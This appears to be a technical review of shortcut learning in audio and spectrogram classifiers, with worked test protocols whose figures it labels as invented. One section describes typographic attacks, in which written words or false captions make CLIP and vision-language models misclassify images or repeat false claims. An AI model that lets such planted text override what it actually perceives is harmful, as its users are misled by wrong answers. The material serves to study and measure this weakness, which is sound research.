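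The first network may not have been able to detect either difference. Bordovský says that his images stop at 16 kilohertz, below the cutoff, and that he scaled each segment by its own maximum, which removes overall loudness. If he used these settings from the start, the network must have relied on something else.

He cleaned the audio by resampling every track to 32 kilohertz, which removes everything above 16 kilohertz, and matching the loudness. In a further check, removing sound below 250 hertz made little difference to accuracy. The network retrained on cleaned audio scored between 70.6% and 99.2% on the validation images, depending on the epoch, and ended at 89.0%. Each validation track accounts on average for almost 6 percentage points of accuracy, so a couple of tracks could explain the drop from the first network's accuracy.

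The human recordings were still brighter, with up to 13 decibels more energy between about 1 and 9 kilohertz, a range the images show. Bordovský kept this difference because a generator might really fail to reproduce the bright attack of a piano hammer. But the human recordings might also have brighter mastering, the final adjustment of a track's sound before release. Some were composed by Bordovský or his collaborators, and splitting the data by track can put one person's production style in both the training and validation sets.

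The cleaned network labelled one held-out Suno track as generated with 91.0% confidence and one held-out human track as real with 97.3%. It misclassified a track from Udio, another generator. It also labelled two punk rock tracks as real with 100% confidence, although one of them was generated. These individual examples show that the network can fail on unfamiliar music, but not how often it fails or whether brightness was the reason.

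### When a difference is a legitimate clue

Bordovský calls a class difference a confound if it is an accident of data collection, and legitimate if it is intrinsic to how a generator makes music. This distinction is hard to apply to his own results. He treats the 18-kilohertz cutoff as a confound, yet both classes were high-bitrate MP3 files, and he concludes that the cutoff came from the generated signal, not the file format. A service that only needed to flag untouched files from that version of Suno could reasonably use the cutoff, but it would stop working after a software update or if somebody saved human recordings in a format that discards high frequencies.

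Whether a clue is legitimate depends partly on the intended use. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon give the example of tempo, which helps to identify a dance style because some steps are feasible only at certain speeds. But a system meant to recognise rhythmic patterns should give the same answer when the music is played somewhat faster. Likewise, recognising the artist helps to tag a fixed collection by genre, but it is not evidence that a system has learned what defines the genre. The researchers doubt that GTZAN's inaudible sound is a legitimate clue for any real problem.

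A model can also rely too heavily on a legitimate clue. A waltz played slightly faster is still a waltz, so a classifier that changes its answer has learned the tempos in its training recordings too narrowly. *El Caballo Viejo* notes that tempo and genre don't seem strongly related in another collection, of Latin music. Tempo would be much less useful there to a system that depends on it in the ballroom collection.

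The length of the pause before speech is a poor basis for spoofing detection. Even if synthetic speech usually starts without a pause, an attacker can easily add half a second of silence. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) describes how speech synthesisers often produce a characteristic voice, which detectors can learn to recognise instead of general signs of synthesis. Although the voice is a real product of the synthesiser, recognising it does little to help detect speech from a different one.

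Bordovský proposes to settle the brightness question by testing his network on human piano recordings from an independent source. If the network classified them as generated, that would suggest it had learned the production style of his own collection. Correct classifications would be less conclusive, because the new recordings might have similarly bright mastering. Changing the brightness of the same tracks would test whether the network uses brightness, but it would not show whether the generator or the mastering caused the difference in brightness.

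The same part of a spectrogram can contain information about both the speaker and the recording conditions. In a recording of someone with dementia, the length of a pause may reflect difficulty in finding a word, while the noise during the pause reflects the room and the recorder. A network could use either one to classify the recording, and cutting out the pauses to remove the noise would also remove the information about their length.

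## Experiments that plant, hide or swap a cue

Liu and colleagues' network, trained only on silences, could recognise patients with Alzheimer's disease. A network trained on whole recordings might use the noise, the speech or both. To find out what a particular model uses, researchers have to change the suspected cue and leave everything else the same. If the model's outputs then change, either the cue or a side effect of the edit must be responsible. Planting a cue makes the test clearer, because the experimenters know exactly what they added and can compare the result with the same data without it.

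In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) say that a fake-speech detector has a shortcut if a feature is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation depends on that feature even when the actual traces of synthesis stay the same. Researchers can establish the association from dataset statistics, but they need an intervention to establish the dependence. A drop in accuracy on new data isn't enough evidence of a shortcut, because a poor telephone line can make speech harder to classify even for a detector with no shortcuts.

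### Sounds and backgrounds in SpurAudio

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) planted background sounds behind the sounds a model had to recognise. It studied few-shot classification, in which a model gets only a handful of labelled examples of each new class.

The researchers took recordings from five public datasets and chose 38 foreground classes, such as a pig, a chainsaw or a cough. Two annotators gave each class four unrelated but plausible backgrounds. The chainsaw, for instance, appears with footsteps, wind, a crying baby or rain. The researchers cut or padded both sounds to five seconds, made the background 8 decibels quieter than the foreground and mixed the two. Annotators then rated the mixtures, including on whether the background drowned out the foreground. The researchers kept 16,378 of the 50,116 mixtures.

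In each test, the model received one or five labelled examples from each of five classes and then classified ten new recordings per class, so guessing would score 20%. In matched tests, the new recordings had the same backgrounds as the labelled examples of their class. In changed tests, they had different backgrounds, which could also occur with the other classes. The eight foreground classes had not appeared in training, but the backgrounds had.

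The researchers used three image networks: a small convolutional network called Conv64, ResNet-12 and ResNet-18. The networks received mel-spectrogram arrays directly, so the experiment involved no plot margins. With Conv64, the researchers compared 26 methods and variants from five families:

- Fine-tuning methods train a network on the original classes and then fit a new classifier to the labelled examples.
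- Meta-learning methods practise on many small tasks so that the network can adapt quickly to a new one.
- Metric-based methods compare each new recording with the labelled examples.
- Contrastive methods train the network to place related recordings close together.
- Transductive methods classify all the new recordings in a test together, using the similarities among them.

They also tested 11 methods on large pretrained audio models, including the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST). The table gives percent accuracy with five labelled examples per class, first on matched backgrounds and then on changed ones.

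| Method | Basis for classifying | Conv64 | ResNet-12 | AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Linear classifier | 75.8 → 63.1 | 79.4 → 68.6 | 95.8 → 88.2 |
| Baseline++ | Angle between embeddings | 65.2 → 59.2 | 76.2 → 65.0 | 96.4 → 87.3 |
| Prototypical network | Distance to each class's average embedding | 71.9 → 61.2 | 79.3 → 68.9 | 95.9 → 87.4 |
| DN4 | Matches between local features | 80.6 → 72.6 | 84.1 → 78.4 | 95.2 → 87.1 |
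| Proto-LP | Labels spread among similar recordings | 56.6 → 54.6 | 60.8 → 57.7 | 97.6 → 95.1 |

With five examples, every method on Conv64 lost between 1.0 and 12.7 percentage points of accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Accuracy on matched backgrounds poorly predicted the size of the loss. Baseline and another method, the Relation Network, scored 75.8% and 74.8% on matched backgrounds, but Baseline lost 12.7 points on changed ones and the Relation Network lost only 4.6.

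Gaps were smaller with one example, and three methods on Conv64 did slightly better on changed backgrounds, so the researchers' claim that the gap appears for every method at every number of examples is a little too strong. For the three methods where they varied the number further, the gap widened with more examples and then levelled off. They suggest that extra examples with the same few backgrounds reinforce the background as a cue.

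Large pretrained models had much higher accuracy, partly because their training data already covered these kinds of sound, but most still had substantial gaps. On AST, the gap ranged from 2.6 points with Proto-LP to 17.2 with another method, Hela-VFA. But Proto-LP had a gap of 11.1 points on wav2vec 2.0, which grouped these sounds poorly.

The researchers also removed the background from the new recordings while keeping it in the labelled examples. Accuracy was lower than with matched backgrounds but higher than with changed ones, so a missing background did less harm than a misleading one. Blank titles likewise did less harm than swapped titles in the two-weight model.

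The gap also grew when every background in a class's labelled examples appeared in new recordings of all the other test classes, and when the background was louder. Abu Ayoub and colleagues describe both changes as strengthening the spurious correlation, but a louder background doesn't predict the label any better and is only more "available", in Hermann and colleagues' terms.

### Feature magnitude and direction

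An embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow with a length, or magnitude, and a direction. Abu Ayoub and colleagues measured how a background changed both in Conv64 networks trained with 15 methods. For the prototypical network, the average magnitude was 83.3 for foreground sounds alone and 58.7 for mixtures. The direction changed little, as its cosine similarity to the average direction of clean recordings in the same class fell only from 0.938 to 0.928 (1 means an identical direction). The magnitude shrank with all 15 methods, and the cosine similarity never fell by more than 0.025.

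The researchers conclude that the background mostly affects magnitude, while direction identifies the foreground. This would cause trouble for methods that measure distance. For a new recording's embedding q and a class average p, separated by an angle θ, the squared distance is

$$\|q-p\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|p\|^2-2\,\|q\|\,\|p\|\cos\theta$$

If q has magnitude 58.7 and p has magnitude 83.3, they are 24.6 apart even when they point in the same direction. A method that compares only angles would treat them as identical.

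The measurements show that backgrounds shrink these embeddings, but they don't fully explain the lost accuracy. They compare clean sounds with mixtures, whereas the matched and changed tests both use only mixtures. Baseline++ classifies by angle alone and still lost 6.0 points on Conv64, so some of the misleading information must be in the embeddings' direction. A small change in angle could be enough to cause errors if the classes lie close together.

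On ResNet-12 and AST, Baseline++ lost slightly more accuracy than the ordinary Baseline. The researchers acknowledge that backgrounds also affect direction in deeper ResNets. But they claim that ignoring magnitude, for instance with cosine similarity, shrinks the gap tenfold in large pretrained models, and their figures for Baseline++ contradict this.

SpurAudio's mixtures are synthetic and lack the acoustics of a shared room. Few-shot learning also makes shortcuts unusually hard to avoid, because five examples give a model little evidence that the background is irrelevant. A classifier trained on thousands of varied recordings might depend less on the background.

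### Cues planted in one class of voices

Moving a cue to the other class at test time can reverse a model's answers. *Beyond Silence* (2024) describes how Shim and colleagues applied MP3 compression to only the genuine voices in the training and test data. The detector's equal error rate was 0%. When they compressed the fake voices in the test data instead, the rate rose above 99%, meaning that the detector scored almost every fake as more likely to be genuine than almost every genuine recording.

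*The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) describes a similar failure in detectors trained on data with inaudible watermarks, which some companies add to generated audio to identify its source. Removing the watermark can make a detector classify a fake voice as real, and adding one can make it classify a real voice as fake.

Rubio and colleagues tested a cue that was already in the data, the silence at the start of ASVspoof recordings. They added four seconds of silence instead of trimming it, and measured the detection cost, which combines missed fakes and wrongly rejected genuine voices.

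For a detector trained without special treatment of silence, adding silence to the fakes raised the cost from 0.004 to about 0.26. Adding it to the genuine voices as well barely changed the cost further, as expected if the detector used a long silence as a sign of a genuine voice. For a detector whose training included randomly trimmed silences, the cost rose from 0.203 to about 0.30 when the researchers changed only the fakes, and fell to about 0.18 when they changed both classes.

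The first detector's cost rose more than the second's in absolute terms, by about 0.25 compared with 0.10. Rubio and colleagues emphasise the relative increase, which was more than sixtyfold for the first detector, but this exaggerates the contrast because that detector's cost was initially close to zero. The larger absolute rise supports the view that the first detector had learned silence as a shortcut. However, the added silence was much longer than the silences in the training data, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the increase. The second detector's training also included simulated room echoes and telephone codecs, which may have made it more robust in general.

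### Varying how often the cue matches the label

Researchers who plant a cue can also choose how reliable it is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set. As that share increased, the network recognised fewer of the dogs that lacked the patch and fewer of the ships that had it.

A cue may have little effect unless it matches in enough of the training examples. In language-model agents, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a clear shortcut when the cue matched in at least 80% of the relevant training examples, and very little sign of one at 70% or below. That range probably depends on the task and the model, so it is a poor guide to how many misleading titles a spectrogram dataset could safely contain. Even a perfect correlation doesn't always produce a shortcut. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers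 by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) paired five kinds of sound with an accompanying sound and found evidence of a shortcut in four.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varies the probability that a texture matches the class label, and separates this from making the image harder to see. The difference matters for spectrogram figures because blurred tick labels are harder to read but can still match the class every time.

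### A test protocol for spectrogram figures

Nobody appears to have published a complete set of these tests for spectrogram figures. The following protocol combines designs from studies of audio, photographs and medical scans, and all its results are invented for illustration.

Suppose a network sorts saved figures into ten classes. The test set has 500 figures, 50 from each class, and the network classifies 450 of them correctly. The researchers still have the spectrogram arrays, know where the plot area lies in each figure, and have made sure that no recording is in both the training and test sets.

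### Step 1: train a classifier on the margin alone

The researchers paint the plot area of every figure in one flat colour and train a new network on what remains. They paint exactly the plot area, so any differences in layout stay visible.

A network that learned nothing would get about 50 of the 500 test figures right, or 10%. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), about 6.7 figures or 1.3 percentage points. Guessing would score above 13% only about once in 80 tests, so a score above that is good evidence that the margin carries information about the label.

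This threshold assumes that the figures are independent. If they came from only 100 recordings, each providing five figures with the same margin, the standard deviation could be as high as 3 points. The score would then have to exceed about 16%. The researchers can also shuffle the labels between recordings, repeat the training many times and see how high the score gets by chance.

Suppose that the margin-only network scores 35%. The margins clearly contain information, but the original network may not use it.

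A score near 10% doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The margin-only network may have trained poorly, or the margin may be informative only in combination with the plot area. For example, a network might need both the numbers on a colour bar and the colours in the plot to predict the class.

### Step 2: mask the margin at test time

Next, the researchers cover the margins of the test images and test the original network on them without retraining it. Suppose its accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. The network may have relied on a cue in the margins, but its accuracy could also have fallen because the covered images are unlike any in its training data.

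A control network helps separate these explanations. The researchers train it on the same figures after shuffling the margins between classes, so the margins look normal but don't predict the label. If masking lowers this network's accuracy from 84% to 80%, unfamiliarity might account for about 4 of the original network's 18 lost points. This is only an estimate, because the two networks may react differently to a blank border. The researchers can also give every test figure the same ordinary-looking margin, with a neutral title and identical tick labels, to remove the margin differences between classes without leaving the border blank.

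If accuracy barely changes, the network may still depend on the margin. As in the two-weight example, it can use the sound when the title is missing but follow the title when it conflicts with the sound.

### Step 3: swap margins between classes

The researchers now replace each test figure's margin with that of a randomly chosen figure from another class, leaving the plot area unchanged. As a control, they also swap margins between figures of the same class, which reproduces any traces of editing but keeps the class information. The table shows invented results for the 500 figures.

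| Source of the new margin | Prediction unchanged | Changed to the source's class | Changed to another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 488 | 4 | 8 |
| Different class | 360 | 120 | 20 |

Swapping margins within a class changes 12 predictions, and swapping them between classes changes 140. If those 140 changes were spread evenly over the nine other classes, about 16 would match the class of the new margin. Instead, 120 do, so the margin shifts predictions towards its own class. An unfamiliar or damaged image would not normally have this effect.

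Researchers should also record how each class's score changes, because a swap can shift a score without changing the prediction, as it did in DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray study.

Swapping the title, tick labels and colour bar separately can show which of them affects the model's answer. Tick labels need particular care because swapping them can change what the plot means. If the new labels put a 1,000-hertz tone at 3,000 hertz, even a model that reads the axis correctly might reasonably change its answer. Moving the title usually doesn't change the plot's meaning.

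Researchers can test rendering settings inside the plot area by redrawing each array with the colour map, colour range or axis limits used for another class. Margin swaps don't test these settings.

Researchers who have only finished spectrogram images and can't edit them cleanly can look for existing images with a misleading cue. *UNMASK* (2026) uses this approach to screen text classifiers. It takes examples that contain a cue but don't have the cue's usual label, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often for them than for examples without the cue.

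Suppose a colour bar usually accompanies rain, and the network predicts rain for 12 of 40 non-rain figures with a colour bar (30%) and 20 of 400 without one (5%). The difference is about 5.8 standard errors. This suggests that the network uses the colour bar, but it is weaker evidence than a swap because the two sets of figures may also contain different sounds. The comparison cannot be made if the cue always matches the label, because no non-rain figure would then have a colour bar.

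### Step 4: retrain on cropped images

Finally, the researchers train new networks on cropped figures and compare them with networks trained on full figures. They place every plot area at the same position and size on a blank background, so that neither extra detail nor layout affects the comparison. They test both kinds on figures from the original collection and from one that other people recorded and plotted independently. The results, averaged over several training runs, might look like this.

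| Training images | Original collection | Independent collection |
|---|---|---|
| Full figures | 90% | 60% |
| Cropped figures | 84% | 72% |

In this example, cropping lowers accuracy by 6 points on the original collection but raises it by 12 on the independent one. This is expected if the margin was a useful cue in the original collection but misleading or missing elsewhere. The cropped networks are still 12 points less accurate on the independent collection than on the original. This gap could come from rendering settings, recording artefacts or real differences between the sounds.

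If a network retrained on cropped spectrograms did as well on the original collection as the original network, the margin would be unnecessary for good performance there. The original network might still use the margin, because retraining tests what a new network can learn without it.

Results on independent data can mislead in both directions. Removing a shortcut may bring no improvement if the new data differ in other ways, as the foreign scans did in Mikolaj and colleagues' ultrasound study. But a network that uses the margin will keep its high score if the independent data share the original correlation, as they might if both laboratories used the species name as the title.

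### Checking the tests with a planted title

If all these tests find nothing, the researchers need to know whether the tests could have detected a shortcut. They can plant one by adding a title to every training figure and choosing how often it names the correct class. With ten classes, they might train one network with randomly chosen titles, which would be correct 10% of the time, and four more with titles that are correct in 50%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the training figures.

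Researchers then repeat the masking and swapping tests on the networks trained with the planted title. If the tests detect the title when it is 95% reliable but not when it is 80% reliable, either the network didn't learn to use the less reliable title or the tests weren't sensitive enough to show that it did. If the tests miss the title even at 100%, a negative result for the original margins is only weak evidence that the network ignores them. The planted cue should also resemble the suspected one, because a large printed title may be easier for a network to use than an extra digit in a tick label.

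## Vision-language models and the words printed on a spectrogram

A title planted on a spectrogram can influence an ordinary classifier only after training has linked the title's pixels to a class, and a nonsense word would work as well as "rain". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, may be able to read "rain" above a spectrogram and answer with it the first time it receives such a figure.

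Many vision-language models combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, with a language model, which uses those numbers and the user's question to write an answer. They learn from large collections of pictures paired with text. Words inside these pictures often match the contents, as when a photograph of a bakery includes its sign, so relying on them usually helps. Because the model learns this correlation in earlier training, it can rely on words printed on a spectrogram even if the spectrogram collection has no such correlation.

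The titles that can act as shortcuts differ between a trained classifier and a vision-language model that has seen no labelled examples. If researchers recorded all their rain at Site 4, the title "Site 4" would be a perfect cue for the classifier but useless to the vision-language model. A figure titled "Rain" could give the vision-language model the answer even if no other figure had a title. Fine-tuning that model on labelled spectrograms could make it depend on both kinds of title.

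### GPT-4o and environmental sounds

Dixit and colleagues compared spectrograms with and without axis labels as a preliminary step. In their main experiment, they also gave GPT-4o example spectrograms of each class, with the class name in the accompanying text. It then correctly classified 59.00% of the 400 clips in ESC-10, a public collection of environmental sounds, where guessing would score 10%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the audio itself, scored 49.62%. The researchers don't mention titles on their images.

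The preliminary tests, which gave GPT-4o no examples, also varied the loudness scale and the type of spectrogram. A linear loudness scale raised accuracy from 27.50% to 30.00%, while a mel spectrogram lowered it to 25.00%. But with one example per class, mel spectrograms did better than ordinary ones, at 73.75% compared with 60.00%. The best way to draw a spectrogram for such a model may therefore depend on whether it receives examples.

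Three experts from audio and speech laboratories classified 80 of the same spectrograms and scored 57.5%, 67.5% and 71.25%. Their combined answers were correct for 72.5%, compared with 73.75% for GPT-4o, a difference of one clip. The researchers had used those 80 clips to choose their settings for GPT-4o, and its lower score on the full collection suggests that the 80 clips were favourable to it. The experts didn't classify the other clips. On 100 clips from 50 classes, GPT-4o scored 14%.

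These results are for the models available in September 2024. No newer vision-language model seems to have a published score for ESC-10 spectrograms, so it is unclear how much better current models would do.

### Spoken words and a shortcut in the answer options

*Seeing isn't Hearing* sets a harder task, in which a model receives a spectrogram of a spoken word and must pick that word from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The spectrograms come from recordings of synthetic voices speaking 4,068 English words. The wrong options include one word that sounds similar to the correct one and one that sounds very different. In some versions, the options are in phonetic symbols, or the image also shows the waveform.

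Six openly available models, two each from the Qwen 2.5-VL, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3 families, all scored around 25% without extra training. Fine-tuning raised the score of the smaller model in each family, especially InternVL 3. But the fine-tuned models did not do significantly better with the images than without them, so they had probably learned patterns in the answer options.

An early version of the test had a more obvious flaw of this kind. Models learned to score 50% without any image, because the correct word and the most similar wrong option often differed by a single sound, as "sheer" and "cheer" do. A model could rule out the two words that didn't resemble any other option and guess between the remaining two. The researchers then limited how much the options could overlap, though some bias evidently remained. Testing the model without the image can reveal this kind of shortcut,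 which cropping the image cannot remove.

One of the researchers, a trained phonetician, answered 75 of 100 questions correctly. The images therefore contained enough information to identify most of the words, but the models could hardly use it. If each figure were titled with the spoken word, a model that could read the title would probably score far above 25% without interpreting the spectrogram.

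### Written words that override photographs

The first well-known cases of written words misleading an image model involved CLIP, which converts images and phrases into lists of numbers and matches each image to the phrase with the most similar list. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify it as whatever the label named. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes the weakness to CLIP's training, which teaches it to match images with text.

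*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The researchers made a second version of each photograph with the word covered and a third with the same word in a printed font. Every model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

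| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The version of CLIP in the table labelled about two-thirds of the photographs with the written word, although it recognised almost every object when the word was covered.

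The three LLaVA models use this version of CLIP as their vision encoder, but the largest was much less susceptible. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model reduces the problem. But a 13B version of LLaVA 1.6 scored 58.0% with handwritten words, about the same as the 7B version, so the improvement isn't steady.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2.7 points with handwritten false words and 4.9 with printed ones, or about 31 and 57 photographs. A false title on a spectrogram might affect it more, because it recognised nearly every object in these photographs but far fewer of the sounds in Dixit and colleagues' spectrograms. The image would therefore provide weaker evidence against the title.

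### Misleading text on charts

A chart is a closer comparison because it has a title and axes. *VisAudit* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can diagnose and repair faulty charts, includes charts whose titles have been replaced with plausible but false ones. The false title must not repeat the main nouns of the original, and nothing else in the chart changes. This design is almost right for spectrograms, but it tests whether a model can find a false title rather than whether it can answer correctly despite one. A model could find the false title when asked to look for faults and still be misled by it when asked what the chart shows.

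Valentim and Dhanoa (2025), in *The Plot Thickens*, measured how titles affect answers from GPT-4o and a Gemini model. They compared neutral titles, such as "Monthly Oil Price History in 2015", with suggestive ones, such as "Oil Prices Spike Between April and June". Suggestive titles lowered accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small effect. These titles drew attention to one feature of the data without contradicting it, so a false title could probably have a larger effect. Changing the colour palette had no significant effect.

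The evidence about false captions is better. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) took 100 charts from scientific papers and added two or three plausible but false claims to each caption. They then asked models to describe the charts and calculated the share of false claims for which the description followed the chart instead of the caption.

| Model | Share of false claims resisted |
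|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% |

Words can therefore override a chart in recent models too, but the size of the effect varies widely. Oamen and colleagues suspect that some models learn during training to trust the text they receive over the image. They argue that weak chart-reading can't explain the effect, because Gemma resisted more false claims than Phi-4 despite describing charts less well. But by their own scores, Gemma described the original charts better than Phi-4 did (69.1 out of 100, against 62.2).

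Most models described charts better with an altered, partly false caption than with no caption, presumably because the rest of the caption was accurate. An overall quality score could therefore rise even as a model repeated false claims.

### The case for keeping axis labels

Readers need axis labels to tell which frequencies a spectrogram shows. A bright line halfway up an unlabelled spectrogram might be at 4,000 hertz or 11,000 hertz, depending on the range, and at a much lower frequency if the axis is logarithmic. A classifier trained on figures with identical axes can do without the labels, because a given height always represents the same frequency. A vision-language model given one figure and no examples needs the labels to determine the scale, unless the prompt states it.

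Removing the labels could therefore discard task information. But titles and file names usually describe the recording or name the answer, without helping anyone interpret the spectrogram. Exceptions include titles that give the units of the colour scale or the time of day when a bird was singing.

Removing axis labels made no clear difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, although there are reasons to expect them to help. Models may also fail to use labels properly. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet (2026) reports that accuracy on misleading charts fell on average to the level of random guessing. Such charts include those with truncated or inverted axes, which mainly deceive readers who judge by shape and ignore the numbers.

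Leaving uninformative text in place seems to do little harm. Kodali and Berleant (2023), in *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on Images with Superimposed Text*, added text to medical images and trained an older kind of model to answer questions about them. They put the text in the training images, the test images, both or neither. The single-word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.56 in all four cases, though two-word phrases matched slightly less often when the training images had text. The experiment treated the text as clutter, such as a patient number or a date, so it doesn't show what happens when the text names an answer.

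Keeping the axis labels is reasonable if they are identical in every figure. If the frequency range varies between classes, the labels show the scale but also let a model identify the class. Drawing every figure with the same range prevents this and keeps the units.

Blurring the labels is a poor compromise. When Oamen and colleagues blurred chart labels that nothing else in the figure revealed and asked models about them, GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged uncertainty in 71%. A blurred frequency label could therefore lead a model to assume the wrong scale. If only one label on an axis is blurred, a model may work it out from the neighbouring labels.

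### A false title on a spectrogram

Nobody appears to have tested a vision-language model on spectrograms with false titles. The experiment would be easy to run, because the swapping test used on trained classifiers would not require training a vision-language model. Researchers could plot each array four times, with no title, a neutral title, the correct class as the title and a wrong class as the title, then count how often the model's answer changes to the class in the title.

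Researchers should also ask the model to copy out the title, because a model that ignores a false title may simply have failed to read it. *SimpleOCR* (2026) found that one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored an average of 6.9 percentage points lower on four reasoning tests when the question was printed inside the image instead of supplied as text. Dixit and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus solely on the patterns in the spectrogram, and that instruction might also weaken the effect of a title.

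Relying on a figure's title can be reasonable, because titles on published figures are usually correct and someone who asks what a figure shows would want the model to use all of it. But even correct titles are a problem in a test of how well a model interprets sound, because the model could get full marks by copying them.

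## Heat maps and other explanations as detectors

Heat maps and other explanations might point to a cue that nobody has thought of, whereas masking and swapping can test a cue only if somebody already suspects it. In experiments with planted cues, explanations often mark the cue's location, but there is little evidence that people who don't know about the cue would notice it from the explanation.

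### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Many heat maps for convolutional networks come from gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each showing where the network detected one kind of pattern. Grad-CAM combines them in five steps:

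1. Run the image through the network and choose the score of one class, before the network turns its scores into probabilities.
2. Calculate how much that score would change if each cell of each feature map changed slightly.
3. Average these gradients over each feature map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together and set negative values to zero.
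5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image, blending between neighbouring cells.

If y is the class score, A with superscript k is feature map number k, and Z is the number of cells in it, the weights and the heat map L are

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to dark streaks and has the value 5 in the cells over a title, while another responds to a bird call and has the value 4 in the cells over the call. If their weights are 0.2 and 0.1, the heat map's value is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 over the title and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 over the call, so the title is the hottest part.

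Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class. If the title "Rain" lowers a network's score for "dog", the heat map for "dog" will not highlight the title, but the heat map for "rain" might. Software also tends to rescale each heat map so that its highest value is 1, which makes some region look important even if no region affects the score much.

### Why axis labels blur into the plot area

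The grid is coarse. It has 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used. In a ResNet-50 with an input of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

In a default Matplotlib figure resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the left margin is 28 pixels wide, so the frequency labels, the axis line and the first 4 pixels of the plot area share one column of heat map cells. The bottom margin is about 25 pixels high, so the time labels share a row of cells with the lowest 7 pixels of the plot area. On a linear axis from 0 to 11,025 hertz, those pixels show everything below about 470 hertz. A hot cell in that row could mean that the network used either a time label or electrical hum.

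Enlarging the grid spreads the heat further. If only the leftmost column is hot, the enlarged map is still at about 63% of its full value at the edge of the plot area and reaches zero about 20 pixels inside it. As in the hospital X-ray networks, each cell also depends on pixels well outside its own square.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM locates objects in ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the largest hot region. With VGG-16, the top prediction had the wrong class in 30.4% of cases, and either the wrong class or an unacceptable box in 56.5%. The box was therefore unacceptable for about 38% of the correctly classified photographs. Some of these boxes may still have accurately shown what the network used, since a network can recognise an object from one small part of it.

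Selvaraju and colleagues recover detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a finer map from guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels while discarding negative signals. Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers also have a finer grid, but they found that these maps distinguish classes less well.

### Relevance propagation and clusters of heat maps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give a value to every pixel. It starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. In its basic form, the relevance of unit j is

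$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

where a is a unit's output, w is the weight of a connection, and k runs over the units in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received inputs of 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2. Practical versions change the formula slightly to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. An LRP map can be fine enough to separate a tick label from the sound beside it.

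Each heat map explains a single decision. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), developed by the group that found the watermark on pictures of horses, is used to find patterns across a dataset. It computes LRP maps for many images of a class, shrinks them to a common size and sorts them with spectral clustering, which links each map to the ones most similar to it and finds groups with few links between them. A person then looks at examples from each group. If one group's maps all highlight the same corner, the network may be using something printed there.

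Clustering heat maps helps most with a shortcut that affects only some images. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rain figures have a title and the network uses it. Someone who inspects ten random heat maps has an 82% chance of seeing none of the 20, whereas clustering could put them in a separate group. Titles should suit this method because they always appear in the same place, while bird calls occur at different times. A cue spread over the whole plot area, such as the colour map, would be much harder to recognise from where the heat appears.

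Even then, a person has to decide whether each recurring pattern is spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that users are often reluctant to check large numbers of examples. It also notes that all these methods depend on explanations being able to reveal shortcuts, an assumption researchers rarely state. One way to test this assumption is to plant a cue and check whether the explanation reveals it.

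### Finding coughs in happy speech

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) took a collection of emotional speech and added a cough at a random moment to every recording labelled "happy" and to no others. The network's AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it had almost certainly learned to use the coughs.

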